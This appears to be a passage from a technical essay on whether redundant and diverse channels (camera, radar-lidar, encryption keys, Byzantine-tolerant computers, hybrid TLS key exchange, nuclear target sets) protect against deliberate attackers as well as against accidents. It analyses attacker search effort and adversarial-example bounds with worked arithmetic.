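Now suppose there are a billion possible inputs, and each channel still fails on one in 1,000. Each channel then has a million failing inputs, and the expected overlap is 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1,000. The chance that the overlap is empty is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. A random demand still defeats both channels one time in a million, so the redundancy figure is unchanged, but the existence of an input that an attacker could use to defeat both has gone from likely to practically certain. In general, with N equally likely inputs and a failure probability of p per channel, the overlap is empty with a probability of about e^(−Np²), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. For a camera, N is the number of possible images. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, and if each can take 256 levels, N has more than 360,000 digits.

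The exhaustive searcher's 63% chance of success depends on the failing inputs being scattered, but real faults often make a program fail on a whole patch of neighbouring inputs. Suppose the million inputs form 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and each channel fails on one entire block, chosen at random. Each channel still fails on one input in 1,000, the expected overlap is still one input, and a random demand still defeats both channels with an average probability of one in a million. But the two blocks have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coinciding, so the searcher's chance of success falls to 0.1%. Adding inputs raises that chance only if it also adds separate patches where the channels fail.

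Even when the failure probabilities are correct and the faults did arise independently, the attacker's chance of success in a system of this size can be anywhere from 0.1% to 63%. It depends on the shape of the failure regions, which no redundancy figure measures. The many joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment suggest that overlaps between these regions are common in real programs.

### Searching one channel first

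An attacker can run channel A alone on all million inputs, then run channel B only on the 1,000 that made A fail. The other inputs are useless to the attacker, whatever B does with them, because A handles them correctly.

The saving is valuable when one channel is much easier to test than the other. An attacker with a copy of a car's camera software could use a home computer to find inputs that make it fail, then try only those on a car with a working radar and lidar. If the attacker also has a quicker way to find A's failures than trying every input, A needs fewer than a million runs.

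Safety researchers have developed such methods for their own tests. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures, using data from earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent, which failed more often but in related ways. They then tested the agent from the starting conditions that the network rated most dangerous. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, the median across five agents was about 110,000 trials to produce a fall with random testing and 33 with the guided search. In a driving simulator, the figures were 1,000 and 5.

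*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, by Kochenderfer (2026), reports a similar result for a commercial self-driving truck system. Two guided methods found simulated collisions during merging and cut-in manoeuvres where ordinary random simulation found none, so a developer who had relied on the random runs would have had no collisions to report.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) is the closest parallel to filtering on A. It describes a method that uses the failures of a stand-in system to choose tests for the real one. With the same number of tests, the method found up to twice as many failures as the strongest alternative. It has to correct for failures that only the stand-in has, and an attacker who starts from A's failures faces the same difficulty, because most of those failures may not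 affect B. None of these searches had to defeat two redundant channels at once, but they show that the number of random trials between failures is a poor measure of how long a searcher will need to find one.

### How near the closest joint failure lies

Counting the inputs that cause joint failure does not measure how far the nearest one is from a typical input. This distance matters because an attacker often starts from an ordinary scene and can change it only slightly. For one kind of input distribution, a geometric result about this distance holds whatever the shape of the failure region.

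Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a picture that a classifier handles correctly and add Gaussian noise, which means shifting each of its n brightness values by a separate random amount with standard deviation σ. Let μ, below one half, be the probability that the noisy picture falls in some failure set. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, then limits how far a typical noisy picture can be from that set:

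median distance to the nearest failure ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Distance here is straight-line distance in n dimensions, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A failure set with a flat boundary reaches the limit. A single normally distributed quantity falls more than six standard deviations below its mean about once in a billion, so a flat-sided set with a probability of one in a billion begins about 6σ from the centre. The theorem implies that a set of any other shape with the same probability is at least as close to the median point.

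For μ equal to one in a billion, at least half of all noisy pictures are within about 6σ of a failure. By the fuller form of the theorem, at least 99% are within about 8.3σ. These distances are short compared with the typical length of the noise, which is σ√n, or about 388σ for an image with 150,528 values. A shift of 6σ is about 1/65 of that length. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each value by about 1.5% of the noise's standard deviation.

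Since the theorem applies to any set, it applies to a common failure region. Suppose the noise in the camera image is independent of the noise in the radar signal, and each channel fails beyond a flat boundary 4σ from the centre of its own inputs. Each then fails about 3.2 times in 100,000, and both fail together about once in a billion. Even though the channels are independent, an attacker starting at the centre can make both fail by moving 4σ in each signal, a total distance of only √(4² + 4²) = 5.7σ.

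Ford and colleagues compared the limit with five trained image classifiers. Using a standard search that follows the classifier's own gradients, they found errors at distances close to the limit. So for a given error rate in noise, these classifiers were about as robust as the theorem permits, and their nearest errors were not hard to find. However, the error rates in these experiments were around 1%, far above one in a billion. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar link, for any model, between the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error when points are spread over a sphere.

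The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to a car. The one-in-a-billion figure must be a probability under the Gaussian noise, and a figure from road traffic is not, because traffic scenes do not follow a Gaussian distribution. The attacker must start from a typical noisy input and be able to adjust every value in it separately, which is easy in a stored image file but hard with paint. The right answer must also stay the same after the change. The theorem does not apply if the system can eliminate its failures under noise entirely, but Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images did not come close to this.

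An attacker may not be able to find an error even if one is a short distance away. With 150,528 directions to choose from, almost all random steps of the right length will miss. For some kinds of input, however, an efficient search provably exists. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), the n parts of an input vary independently, and distance is the number of parts that the attacker changes. An attacker whose computing time is polynomial in n can then raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 99% by changing on the order of √n parts. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends such attacks to classifiers with much lower initial error rates.

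*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) refutes the idea that an attacker can always produce a nearby failure. It constructs a task in which every input carries a short digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. Misclassified inputs with valid signatures exist close to ordinary ones, but an attacker would have to forge a signature to produce one, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The paper leaves open whether practical tasks such as image classification can have the same protection. The construction offers little direct help to a car's perception, because a pedestrian carries no signature for a camera to check.

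### What the attacker must have

The argument fails if the common failure region is empty, meaning that no input makes all the channels fail. Neither low failure rates nor independence can show that the region is empty, and if the channels have design faults, independence implies that it is not. But an engineer might design the channels so that their failures cannot coincide, at least for some class of inputs. An attacker limited to that class would gain no advantage from choosing the input.

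The overlap must also contain a condition the attacker can create. A stranger outside the fence of a nuclear plant cannot set the temperatures and pressures inside the reactor. A car is more exposed, because anyone can put an object beside a public road. Even so, a combination of pixels and radar echoes that defeats both channels on a computer may not correspond to any object that anyone could build. Experiments are needed to find out whether a person could make a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel fail together on a street.

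Last, the attacker must be able to find the input and pay for the search. In the toy system, having copies of both programs raised the attacker's chance of success from 49% to 58%. The gap is wider in larger systems, because an attacker who knows nothing about the channels can only guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. An attacker with copies of both programs can search in private until the money runs out, but one who can only place objects in front of passing cars gets few attempts, and each failure may alert the manufacturer.

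## The view that attacker effort can be treated probabilistically

Attackers differ in knowledge and resources, and a system's owner does not know either in advance. Littlewood and Strigini see this uncertainty as a reason to keep using probability when considering attacks. They dispute a belief they often met among security specialists, that probability cannot describe a deliberate act, but they do not claim that a figure estimated for accidents also applies to attacks.

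### Who is uncertain, and about what

Software engineers had a similar dispute about twenty years earlier, when many people argued that software failures had no probability because they were systematic. Littlewood and Strigini answer that "systematic" describes only the failure mechanism, the way a fault turns into a failure. The failure process, which is the series of failures an operator sees, is still uncertain.

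They treat "deliberate" in the same way. An intruder acts on purpose, but the owner does not know who will attack, with what knowledge, or when an attack will first succeed, so new kinds of intrusion appear to the owner as a random process. The intruder is also uncertain about the system. Since a serious attack may happen only once, these probabilities are degrees of belief that cannot be measured by repeating the event.

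This argument covers only the first use of a flaw. Once an intruder has found a hole, others may exploit it heavily until somebody closes it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest measuring security by the time to the first successful intrusion, much as engineers measure reliability by the mean time to failure. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) applies the standard definition of reliability to intrusions in the same spirit:

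R(t) = P(T > t)

Here T is the time until an attacker compromises the system.

Not everyone in security treated attacker effort probabilistically. In *Merging Paradigms of Survivability and Security*, McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003) wrote that security researchers saw faults as statistically dependent events, and that the two communities could disagree about whether a system was survivable. But dependent events also have probabilities, and the covariance term in the formula for diverse channels measures one such dependence.

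The reply is also compatible with what critics of the redundancy calculation say about chosen inputs. An attacker who knows the best input will use it every time, but the owner does not know whether the attacker has that knowledge and can average over the possibilities. Suppose the owner of the toy system with five demands believes that 90% of attackers know nothing and send a random demand, 9% know which demands are hard, and 1% have copies of both programs. Weighting each kind of attacker's chance of success accordingly, the next attack succeeds with probability

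0.9 × 0.0037 + 0.09 × 0.49 + 0.01 × 0.58 = 0.053

That is 14 times the figure for a random demand, and 94% of it comes from the one attacker in ten who is well informed. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends mostly on the owner's guess about how many attackers are well informed.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that such guesses can be very poor. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but they think statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government. They still think the calculation can help engineers compare designs, since one design may be better than another over a wide range of parameter values, and can let outsiders see an expert's assumptions and challenge them.

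### What thirteen servers protect against

Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root name servers as their main example of why nobody can say how much redundancy helps without naming the attack. They discuss password guessing, a shared back door and several other threats.

| Threat | Effect of having 13 servers instead of one |
|---|---|
| Fire, flood or a hardware fault at one site | The chance of losing all 13 this way is negligible |
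| Physical attack on the premises | Close to 13 times the effort |
| Guessing a separate password for each server | About 13 times the effort |
| A massive attack from hijacked computers | Much less than 13 times the effort, because the attacker has not paid for the computers |
| A back door in software that all the servers run | Almost no extra effort |
| Corrupting one server so that it subverts the others | The attacker has 13 places to start instead of one |

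A single precaution has different effects in different rows. If the servers are far apart, an enemy with limited resources is unlikely to be able to raid two at once, so an attack on one site makes a simultaneous attack on another less likely. Distance may give no protection against hijacked computers, which can reach every server over the network.

An owner therefore needs a separate probability for each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini work this out for a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. An attack goes unnoticed only if both detectors miss it, and they cannot both miss a given type more often than the better of them does. Therefore

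P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(type i) × min(QA|i, QB|i)

where QA|i is the fraction of type-i attacks that detector A misses, and QB|i is the same for B.

Suppose detector A misses 1% of password attacks and 40% of malformed-message attacks, while detector B misses 30% and 2%. Then at most 1% of password attacks and 2% of malformed-message attacks get past both detectors. Whatever the mix of attacks, the combined miss rate is no more than 2%, so an attacker gains little by switching to the more promising type. This partly answers the objection that an attacker sets the weights in the average.

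It does so only partly, because the 2% is an average over many malformed messages, and an attacker can look for one that both detectors miss. Littlewood and Strigini recommend defining the types so narrowly that at least one detector does equally well on every attack within a type. If that detector is the better of the two, the limit holds for each individual attack. However, they concede that nobody can know in practice how a detector performs against every possible attack.

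### Searching for the keys to three channels

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, measure an attack by adversary effort, counted in attempts, where a reliability engineer would use hours of service. In their example, three sensors send a motor's position to an industrial motor controller in encrypted messages, each over its own cable, and the controller goes by the majority. An attacker who finds the key to one cable can read confidential data, but needs two keys to forge messages on two cables and give the controller a false position.

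The keys are fixed in the hardware for the life of the machine. An attacker can tap the cables briefly, record some messages, and then spend years trying keys in private. This would be hopeless against sound encryption, so Gashi and colleagues suppose that a flaw, such as a predictable way of choosing keys, has reduced the possible keys to some number T. Each attempt tests one key, and a checksum in the message shows whether that key is correct. After t attempts, the attacker has spent τ = t/T of the effort needed to try all T keys once.

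If the three channels share a key, the attacker has found it with probability τ. If the keys differ, the attacker does best by working on one channel until finding its key before starting on another. Each failed attempt rules out a key, so the next attempt on the same channel is slightly more likely to succeed than a first attempt on a new one.

The chance of finding two different keys then follows from a small piece of geometry. Let u be the fraction of the key space the attacker must go through to reach the first key, and v the fraction for the second. Each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the attacker succeeds if u + v is at most τ. On a square with sides u and v, those points form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length τ, so for τ up to 1

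P(two keys found) = τ²/2

The table shows how much effort each chance of success costs, in multiples of T.

| Chance of success | Effort with one shared key | Effort with different keys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Different keys thus give the most protection against an attacker who would accept a small chance of success, as some would if the target is valuable. They add little when the encryption is weak but a lot when it is already fairly strong. A designer can keep the chance of sabotage below one in a million by keeping the chance of finding a single key below about 1.4 in 1,000, which is nearly the same benefit that independence gives against accidents.

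Accidental failures in a 2-out-of-3 system follow a similar law with a larger constant. If each channel fails independently with probability p, any of the three pairs of channels can fail together, so the system fails with probability of about 3p². For p = 0.01 this is 3 in 10,000. An attacker with τ = 0.01 has the same 0.01 probability of finding a single key, but finds two with a probability of 0.5 in 10,000.

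The attacker does six times worse because accidents can strike all three channels in parallel, while an attacker has to divide one pool of effort among them. If the attacker splits the pool equally, each channel gets τ/3, and the accident formula gives 3(τ/3)² = τ²/3. Working on one channel at a time raises this to τ²/2, which is still only a sixth of the 3τ² for accidents.

Redundancy therefore does better against some deliberate attacks than the independence formula predicts, but only when the attacker's effort is limited. An attacker who can run three searches at once on hijacked computers doesn't have to divide effort among the channels. Each channel gets the full τ, and the chance of success goes back to about 3τ².

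Each of these figures is the probability that an attacker who tries will succeed. Gashi and colleagues leave it to intelligence about the attackers to establish whether and when anyone will try.

### Flaws that come with the components

Gashi and colleagues also consider an attacker who needs hardly any effort. Suppose a fraction q of the encryption products on the market contain a fatal flaw that the attacker knows about, perhaps because somebody at a supplier planted it. The designer cannot tell which products have the flaw.

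With one product in all three channels, the attacker controls the whole system with probability q. With three different products, the attacker needs at least two of them to be flawed. If there are many products to choose from, the probability of this is about

3q² − 2q³

If 10% of products are flawed (q = 10%), using three different products instead of one reduces the risk of sabotage from 10% to 2.8%. But one flawed product is enough to leak confidential data, so the risk of a leak rises from 10% to 1 − (1−q)³, or 27%. Using two products for the three channels is a bad compromise. The risk of sabotage stays at 10%, because one product serves two of the three channels, which is a majority, while the risk of a leak nearly doubles to 19%. If more than half the products are flawed, using three different ones increases both risks.

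Whether diversity is worth the added risk of leaks depends on how much harm each kind of breach would do. For small q, using three products lowers the probability of sabotage by about q and raises the probability of a leak by about 2q, so it is worthwhile if sabotage would do more than twice as much harm as a leak. If three of only seven available products are flawed, sabotage must do more than eight times as much harm. Gashi and colleagues expect many control systems to meet this condition, because sabotage can lead directly to a costly accident.

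A car whose camera and radar-lidar channels can each apply the brakes has a similar weakness. An attacker must defeat both channels to prevent braking, but may need to compromise only one to make the car brake unnecessarily. Gashi and colleagues make the same point about plants where any one protection channel can trigger a shutdown.

### Separate and synchronised attacks

The key-search model assumes that breaking one channel does not make the next easier to break. Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, examined how much an assumption of this kind matters for a 1-out-of-2 protection system. In his model, a successful attack adds failure regions to a channel's software rather than stopping the channel at once. The software then fails on demands it used to handle.

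Popov found that a system's reliability could be more than ten times worse when attackers synchronise their attacks on both channels than when they compromise the channels independently. He did not find this surprising, and gave it as a reason to choose the adversary model carefully. The program he published for these calculations, *A SAN Model of effect of cyber-attacks on reliability*, also covers cases between the two extremes and includes two remedies, patching the software and periodically "cleansing" it of an attack's effects.

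*Quantitative Evaluation of the Efficacy of Defence-in-Depth in Critical Infrastructures* (Netkachov, Popov and Salako, 2019) tests the same distinction on a simulated power grid with 32 substations. The grid's protection devices disconnect overloaded lines, generators and consumers. Each device had one channel in some runs and two different channels in others. An attacker tried to break into a substation once a week on average, and inspections removed any changes the attacker had made. Without attacks, the grid delivered 98.45% of its maximum power. The table gives the further loss from attacks, in percentage points, when every type of device was a target.

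| Inspections | One channel | Two channels, independent attacks | Two channels, synchronised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.33 | 4.02 | 9.15 |
| Yearly | 6.19 | 0.44 | 2.85 |
| Monthly | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

A second channel at least halved the loss in every row, even when the attacker compromised both channels at the same moment. This result is too reassuring, because in the model two compromised channels still break down at separate random times, and the device keeps working until both are down together. A real attacker who controlled both channels could presumably switch them off together, and the second channel would add very little protection.

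The choice of adversary also changed what an operator would conclude from the model. Without inspections, independent attacks did more damage through the devices protecting generators than through those protecting lines or consumers. Synchronised attacks did the most damage through the devices protecting lines. Littlewood and Strigini hoped that comparisons between designs would hold over a wide range of parameter values. Perhaps many do, but in this model the weakest point in the grid depended on what the attacker knew about the devices.

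Other models relax different assumptions. Hiroshima University's *Evaluating systems that keep running under attack* describes a model in which attacks come in correlated bursts, as real attacks tend to. *Stochastic modeling of intrusion tolerant systems based on redundancy and diversity* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 2025) allows the security failures of diverse protections to be correlated, and includes camouflaging components among the defences.

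*Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (2025) shows how much an attack's chance of success can depend on what the attacker knows. It presents a system built from small replicated parts, some of which run in different configurations. An attacker who has two working exploits but does not know which parts run where brings down the whole system less than half the time. An attacker who did know could aim both exploits at parts whose joint failure would make the system fail.

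### What the models fix in advance

In each of these models, the modeller specifies in advance how the attacker behaves. Netkachov and colleagues tried to avoid this. They first simulated a known type of attack in detail, in which the intruder resets a protection device so that it disconnects its line at only 10% above the current load. They then replaced it with an abstract attack that makes a compromised device fail 1,000 times as often. With weekly attacks and monthly inspections, the grid delivered 96.9% of its maximum power under the detailed attack and 97.7% under the abstract one. They concluded that a suitably tuned abstract model might represent attacks that nobody has seen yet.

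Their other results make this hard to believe. With yearly inspections, the two figures were 77% and 92%, and with no inspections they were 22% and 79%. Netkachov and colleagues remark that operators would notice losses as large as those under the detailed attack and fix the cause, which is fair, but it does not make the abstract model more accurate. They also chose the factor of 1,000 after a factor of 10 had almost no effect, so they were tuning the abstract attack to match one whose consequences they already knew. They could not do this for an unknown attack.

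The key-search result also relies on the keys having been chosen independently, according to Gashi and colleagues, who say that finding the first key might make the next one easier to find. If it cuts the search for the second key to a tenth of the key space, using different keys multiplies the effort needed for a 2% chance of success by 3.2 instead of 10. For a 20% chance, the multiplier is 1.25 instead of 3.2, which is unlikely to deter an attacker.

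A worse possibility is a discovery that makes the search unnecessary, such as the rule by which a supplier generates all its keys. If the attacker makes a discovery of this kind with probability c, then

P(two keys found) = c + (1−c)τ²/2

For τ = 0.01, the search alone succeeds with probability 0.00005. If c is only 0.001, the total is 0.00105, which is 21 times as large, and almost all of it is c. The beta-factor formula has the same form, and there too the probability of the shared cause is much larger than the product of the separate probabilities.

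The value of c is harder to estimate than β because it depends on weaknesses nobody has found yet, whereas engineers could estimate β by counting failed valves. Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna (2022), in *Redundancy-Based Intrusion Tolerance Approaches Moving from Classical Fault Tolerance Methods*, list possible sources of these weaknesses. Channels may share a design flaw or an operating environment, sit at one site that an attacker can cut off, or come under the same security policies, which a confidence trickster could exploit. But they say it is challenging to measure how far diversity removes such weaknesses, and simply assume that their channels are different enough. With Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico's later model, an engineer can work out how a given correlation affects a system, but still has to find a realistic value for that correlation.

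Gashi and colleagues accept most of this. They call unjustified assumptions of independence the Achilles' heel of many analyses of redundancy, and they regard choosing realistic parameter values as the foremost problem in assessing security. They present their own results as answers to "what if" questions, such as how much different keys reduce an attacker's chance of success, given a particular search method and number of attempts. An engineer can use such an answer to choose between one key and three. The engineer would also need evidence that c is small before using it as the probability that an attack on the finished system succeeds. Real cases in which one method opened several channels are more informative about c than any model of key search.

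## The view that redundancy must hold against a bounded worst case

Some designers avoid having to guess c, the chance that one discovery opens every channel. They set a limit on what an attacker can do, and then prove that the system stays safe whatever the attacker does within it. For two channels, the requirement is

θA(x) θB(x) = 0 for every x in S

where S is the set of demands that the limit allows. The demand distribution P(x) does not appear, so an attacker who stays inside S gains nothing by choosing x. The designer never has to say how likely an attack is, but does have to explain why attackers will stay inside S.

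### Agreement when some computers are hostile

A 2-out-of-3 vote masks one wrong output only if the two working computers agree, which requires them to start from the same data. A faulty component can prevent this by sending different data to each of them. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presented this difficulty as a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Engineers now call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including the most harmful.

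Suppose a radar unit sends "obstacle" or "clear" to two computers, which then tell each other what they received. Sound computers must end up using the same value, and if the radar unit is sound, it must be the value the unit sent. Lamport and colleagues showed that no procedure guarantees both if any one of the three devices may be hostile. Their argument compares two situations:

- The radar unit is sound and sends "obstacle" to both computers. Computer 2 is hostile and tells computer 1 that it received "clear". Computer 1 must use "obstacle", because a sound radar unit sent it.
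- The radar unit is hostile. It sends "obstacle" to computer 1 and "clear" to computer 2, which correctly reports "clear". Computer 1 receives exactly the same messages as before, so it must use "obstacle" again.

By the same reasoning, computer 2 must use "clear" in the second situation, and the two sound computers disagree.

The three-device case implies that tolerating f hostile devices takes at least 3f + 1 devices in total. Suppose some procedure allowed 3f devices to tolerate f hostile ones. Three computers could then each simulate f of those devices. One hostile computer would control only f simulated devices, so the procedure would still work, and three computers would tolerate a hostile one, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious" of informal reasoning like the three-device argument, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false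 results, and they refer to a rigorous proof elsewhere. They also show that approximate agreement needs the same number of devices.

Four devices are enough to tolerate one hostile device. The source sends its value to three computers, and each computer passes on what it received to the other two. Each computer then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If one computer is hostile, each of the other two still holds two correct copies. If the source is hostile, all three computers hold the same three values and reach the same result. Larger values of f need more rounds of relaying, and the basic procedure takes 9 messages for f = 1, 156 for f = 2 and 3,609 for f = 3.

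If a trusted voter collects the outputs and every computer is guaranteed to receive the same input, 2f + 1 computers are enough, because the non-faulty ones form a majority. The extra f computers are needed when no single component can be trusted to distribute the data.

Agreement among the computers does not make their data correct. If someone at the roadside fools the radar, it may send the same wrong reading to every computer, and they will all act on it. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend redundant sensors as well as redundant computers.

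Lamport and colleagues also show that agreement is possible with any number of traitors if nobody can forge a signed message. For protection against random malfunctions, they suggest a simple signature. The sender multiplies the message by a secret odd number K, divides by P, a power of two, and sends the remainder. A random fault produces the right signature with probability 1/P, which is negligible for a large P. But an attacker who has seen one signed message may be able to work out K. For example, if P is 16, the message is 3 and the signature is 15, then K must be 5, and the attacker can sign anything. Lamport and colleagues knew this, and say that protection against "malicious intelligence" requires proper cryptography.

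### Why an attacker would stop at f

The theorem applies only if at most f devices are hostile. For accidental failures, engineers can use failure rates to justify that condition. If four computers each fail independently with probability 0.001, two or more fail together about six times in a million, so f = 1 is a reasonable limit.

An attacker has no reason to stop at one computer. Di Giandomenico and colleagues point out that someone who has broken into one of several identical copies also knows how to break into the rest. If four computers run the same software and the attacker can reach them all, the number of hostile computers will be zero or four. Thirty-one identical computers would satisfy the formula for f = 10, but the same method would defeat all of them. The proof remains valid, but it doesn't apply here because more than f computers would be hostile.

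Making the copies different gives the limit f some meaning. Di Giandomenico and Masetti, in *Basic aspects in redundancy-based intrusion tolerance*, suspect that using different operating systems or programming languages may not be enough against attack. They expect more from channels that work in different ways, although these cost more. The right value of f depends on how many weaknesses the versions share, which designers have to find out by studying real products.

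### Variants that no single attack can defeat

Another approach is to build the channels so that no single input can defeat them all. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) proposes running two or more variants of a program, generated automatically so that no attack of a stated class can succeed on every variant. Each variant receives a copy of every input, and a monitor restarts them all if their behaviour diverges. The method does not rely on secrets, so it works even if the attacker knows exactly how the variants differ.

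Their main example is address-space partitioning. Many attacks make a program read or write at a memory address that the attacker specifies. An address is a string of bits, and variant 0 uses only addresses that start with 0, while variant 1 uses only addresses that start with 1. If the attacker's address starts with 0, the attack may take over variant 0, but variant 1 has no memory at that address, so the operating system stops variant 1. If it starts with 1, the reverse happens. The monitor lets a request to the operating system through only when both variants have made the same one, so the compromised variant cannot affect anything outside.

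The argument requires that the variants behave identically on ordinary inputs, and that any attack of the stated class that compromises one variant trigger a visible alarm in another. If both hold, the common failure region is empty for that class, whereas independent design faults would leave an overlap.

If the region is empty, the covariance in the formula for diverse channels is −QA·QB, its lowest possible value. Address-space partitioning therefore gives grounds, within one class of attack, for the negative covariance that Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody could yet justify.

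Several kinds of attack fall outside the class:

- An attack may specify a location by its distance from another location, and that distance can be the same in both variants.
- An attacker may be able to overwrite only the later bits of an address already in the program, leaving the first bit correct in each variant.
- An attacker may corrupt a number that the program later adds to a valid address.
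- The program may have a flaw in its logic, such as a missing password check, which every variant reproduces.

The last of these matters most for a car. Two variants of a camera program compute the same function, so a picture that makes one miss a pedestrian makes the other miss them too. Partitioning protects the computer running the perception software from intruders, but it does not improve the perception.

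Cox and colleagues also built variants that resist injected code. Every instruction in a variant carries that variant's tag, and an attacker's code cannot carry the right tag for both. Each class of attack needs a pair of variants that differ only in the relevant property, so designers cannot simply give two variants both protections. Protecting against n classes this way takes n + 1 variants.

The guarantee is weaker for a working system than for the model. Cox and colleagues argue informally that their variants have the two properties, and say that a full proof is unlikely to be feasible for real software. Their first prototype ran the variants on separate machines, and differences between the machines could cause false alarms or help an attacker evade detection. The second ran both variants on one machine under a modified operating system. This removed most of those differences, but the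 guarantee then relied on that operating system, the monitor and the program that generated the variants.

A successful defence may also stop the service, since the monitor shuts down both variants when they diverge. For a web server, that is usually better than letting an intruder in. In a moving car, it would let the attacker disable the software, so the car would need another way to stop safely.

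Later designs cover more attacks, but wider coverage makes it harder to keep the variants equivalent in ordinary use. Volckaert, Coppens and De Sutter, in *Cloning your Gadgets*, place the variants' code at different addresses so that an attacker cannot reuse the same existing code in all of them. Attacks that change only data, such as a value that decides who has access, are harder to stop. Schelfhout, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Diagnosing and Neutralizing Address-Sensitive Behavior in Multi-Variant Execution Systems*, explain that stopping them requires the variants to store their data in different layouts, which can make the variants diverge without any attack. If a program sorts objects by their memory addresses, for example, its variants will print them in different orders, and the monitor cannot distinguish this from an intrusion. They found such behaviour in widely used software libraries.

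### Two key exchanges, either of which is enough

Cryptographers can guarantee security even if either one of two methods fails completely. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers first agree on a secret key over a network that others can read. The established way to do this, elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, will fail if someone builds a large enough quantum computer. ML-KEM, which the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2024, should resist quantum computers, but cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it.

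A hybrid key exchange uses two methods, each of which produces a secret. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, 2026) describes how to do this in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The computers join the two secrets end to end and put the result through a hash function, which scrambles it into a key. An attacker who can work out one secret still needs the other to compute the key.

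The proof is a reduction, meaning that it turns any successful attack on the combination into an attack on one of its parts. Suppose that the elliptic-curve method is completely broken and that somebody has a program that can distinguish the combined key from random bits. To attack ML-KEM, they could take an ML-KEM exchange, add an elliptic-curve exchange of their own making, and run the program on the combination. Its answer would show whether a proposed ML-KEM secret was real or random, which should be infeasible if ML-KEM is sound. So if ML-KEM is sound, no such program exists. The same argument works with the methods swapped. Apart from constant factors,

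advantage against both ≤ min(advantage against A, advantage against B) + advantage against the hash function

where "advantage" means how much better than guessing an attacker can do.

The proof does not require the two methods to fail independently. It shows only that the combination is no easier to break than the stronger method. If a designer thinks each method has a 1% chance of being broken within twenty years, the chance of losing both is therefore at most 1%. Multiplying the two chances would give 1 in 10,000, but that figure has no firm basis because one mathematical discovery might break both methods.

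The way the secrets are combined also matters. Giacon, Heuer and Poettering (2018), in *KEM Combiners*, call one simple combination obviously weak against an active attacker, who can send altered messages and learn the resulting keys. This combination adds the two secrets bit by bit (written ⊕), so adding the same value twice cancels it. Suppose an attacker has recorded messages c1 and c2, which carry the secrets k1 and k2. The attacker replaces c2 with a message whose secret, k2′, they already know, learns k1 ⊕ k2′, and cancels k2′ to obtain k1. Replacing c1 in the same way yields k2. The attacker can then compute the combined key, k1 ⊕ k2, even though both methods were sound.

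Giacon and colleagues prevent this by hashing the messages together with the secrets, so that changing either message produces an unrelated key. Their proof for this version assumes an ideal hash function. They consider relying on the hash function acceptable because the attacks that threaten key exchange, such as those by quantum computers, do limited damage to hash functions.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, has now published these designs. Stebila and colleagues set out the general method in an informational document in July 2026. In August, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) specified three combinations on the standards track. In the one it describes as widely deployed, the browser sends 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM and 32 for the elliptic-curve method, so keeping the older method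 as insurance adds less than 3% to that part of the message.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that the security analysis relies on TLS also using the record of messages exchanged, so the same combination may not be secure in another protocol. They also identify a common cause of failure that the reduction does not cover. Both methods need random numbers, and if both get them from the same insecure generator, what one method discloses about the generator can compromise the other.

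### Target sets in a nuclear plant

Planners who protect redundant equipment at nuclear plants from sabotage also start from a stated limit. This limit, called the design basis threat, describes the attackers a plant must be able to withstand, including their numbers, weapons, skills and inside help. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules describe trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons, and may have a vehicle bomb and an accomplice among the staff, but the exact numbers are secret.

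Planners then list the target sets, the smallest combinations of equipment whose joint loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Safety analysts use similar combinations to calculate accident risk, multiplying the failure probabilities within each one. Security planners don't use those probabilities, because an attacker can destroy everything in a set in one attack.

Imagine a reactor with two ways to cool its core after attackers have cut the power lines outside the fence. An electric pump needs a diesel generator, and a steam-driven pump needs a water tank. There are four target sets:

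- the electric pump and the steam-driven pump
- the electric pump and the tank
- the generator and the steam-driven pump
- the generator and the tank

To prevent damage, the guards must save at least one item in every set. They could do this by protecting the electric pump and its generator, because every set contains one of them. If they protected only the two pumps, the attackers could still destroy the generator and the tank. In a car, the equivalent is to protect one whole channel, including its sensors, computer, power supply and connection to the brakes.

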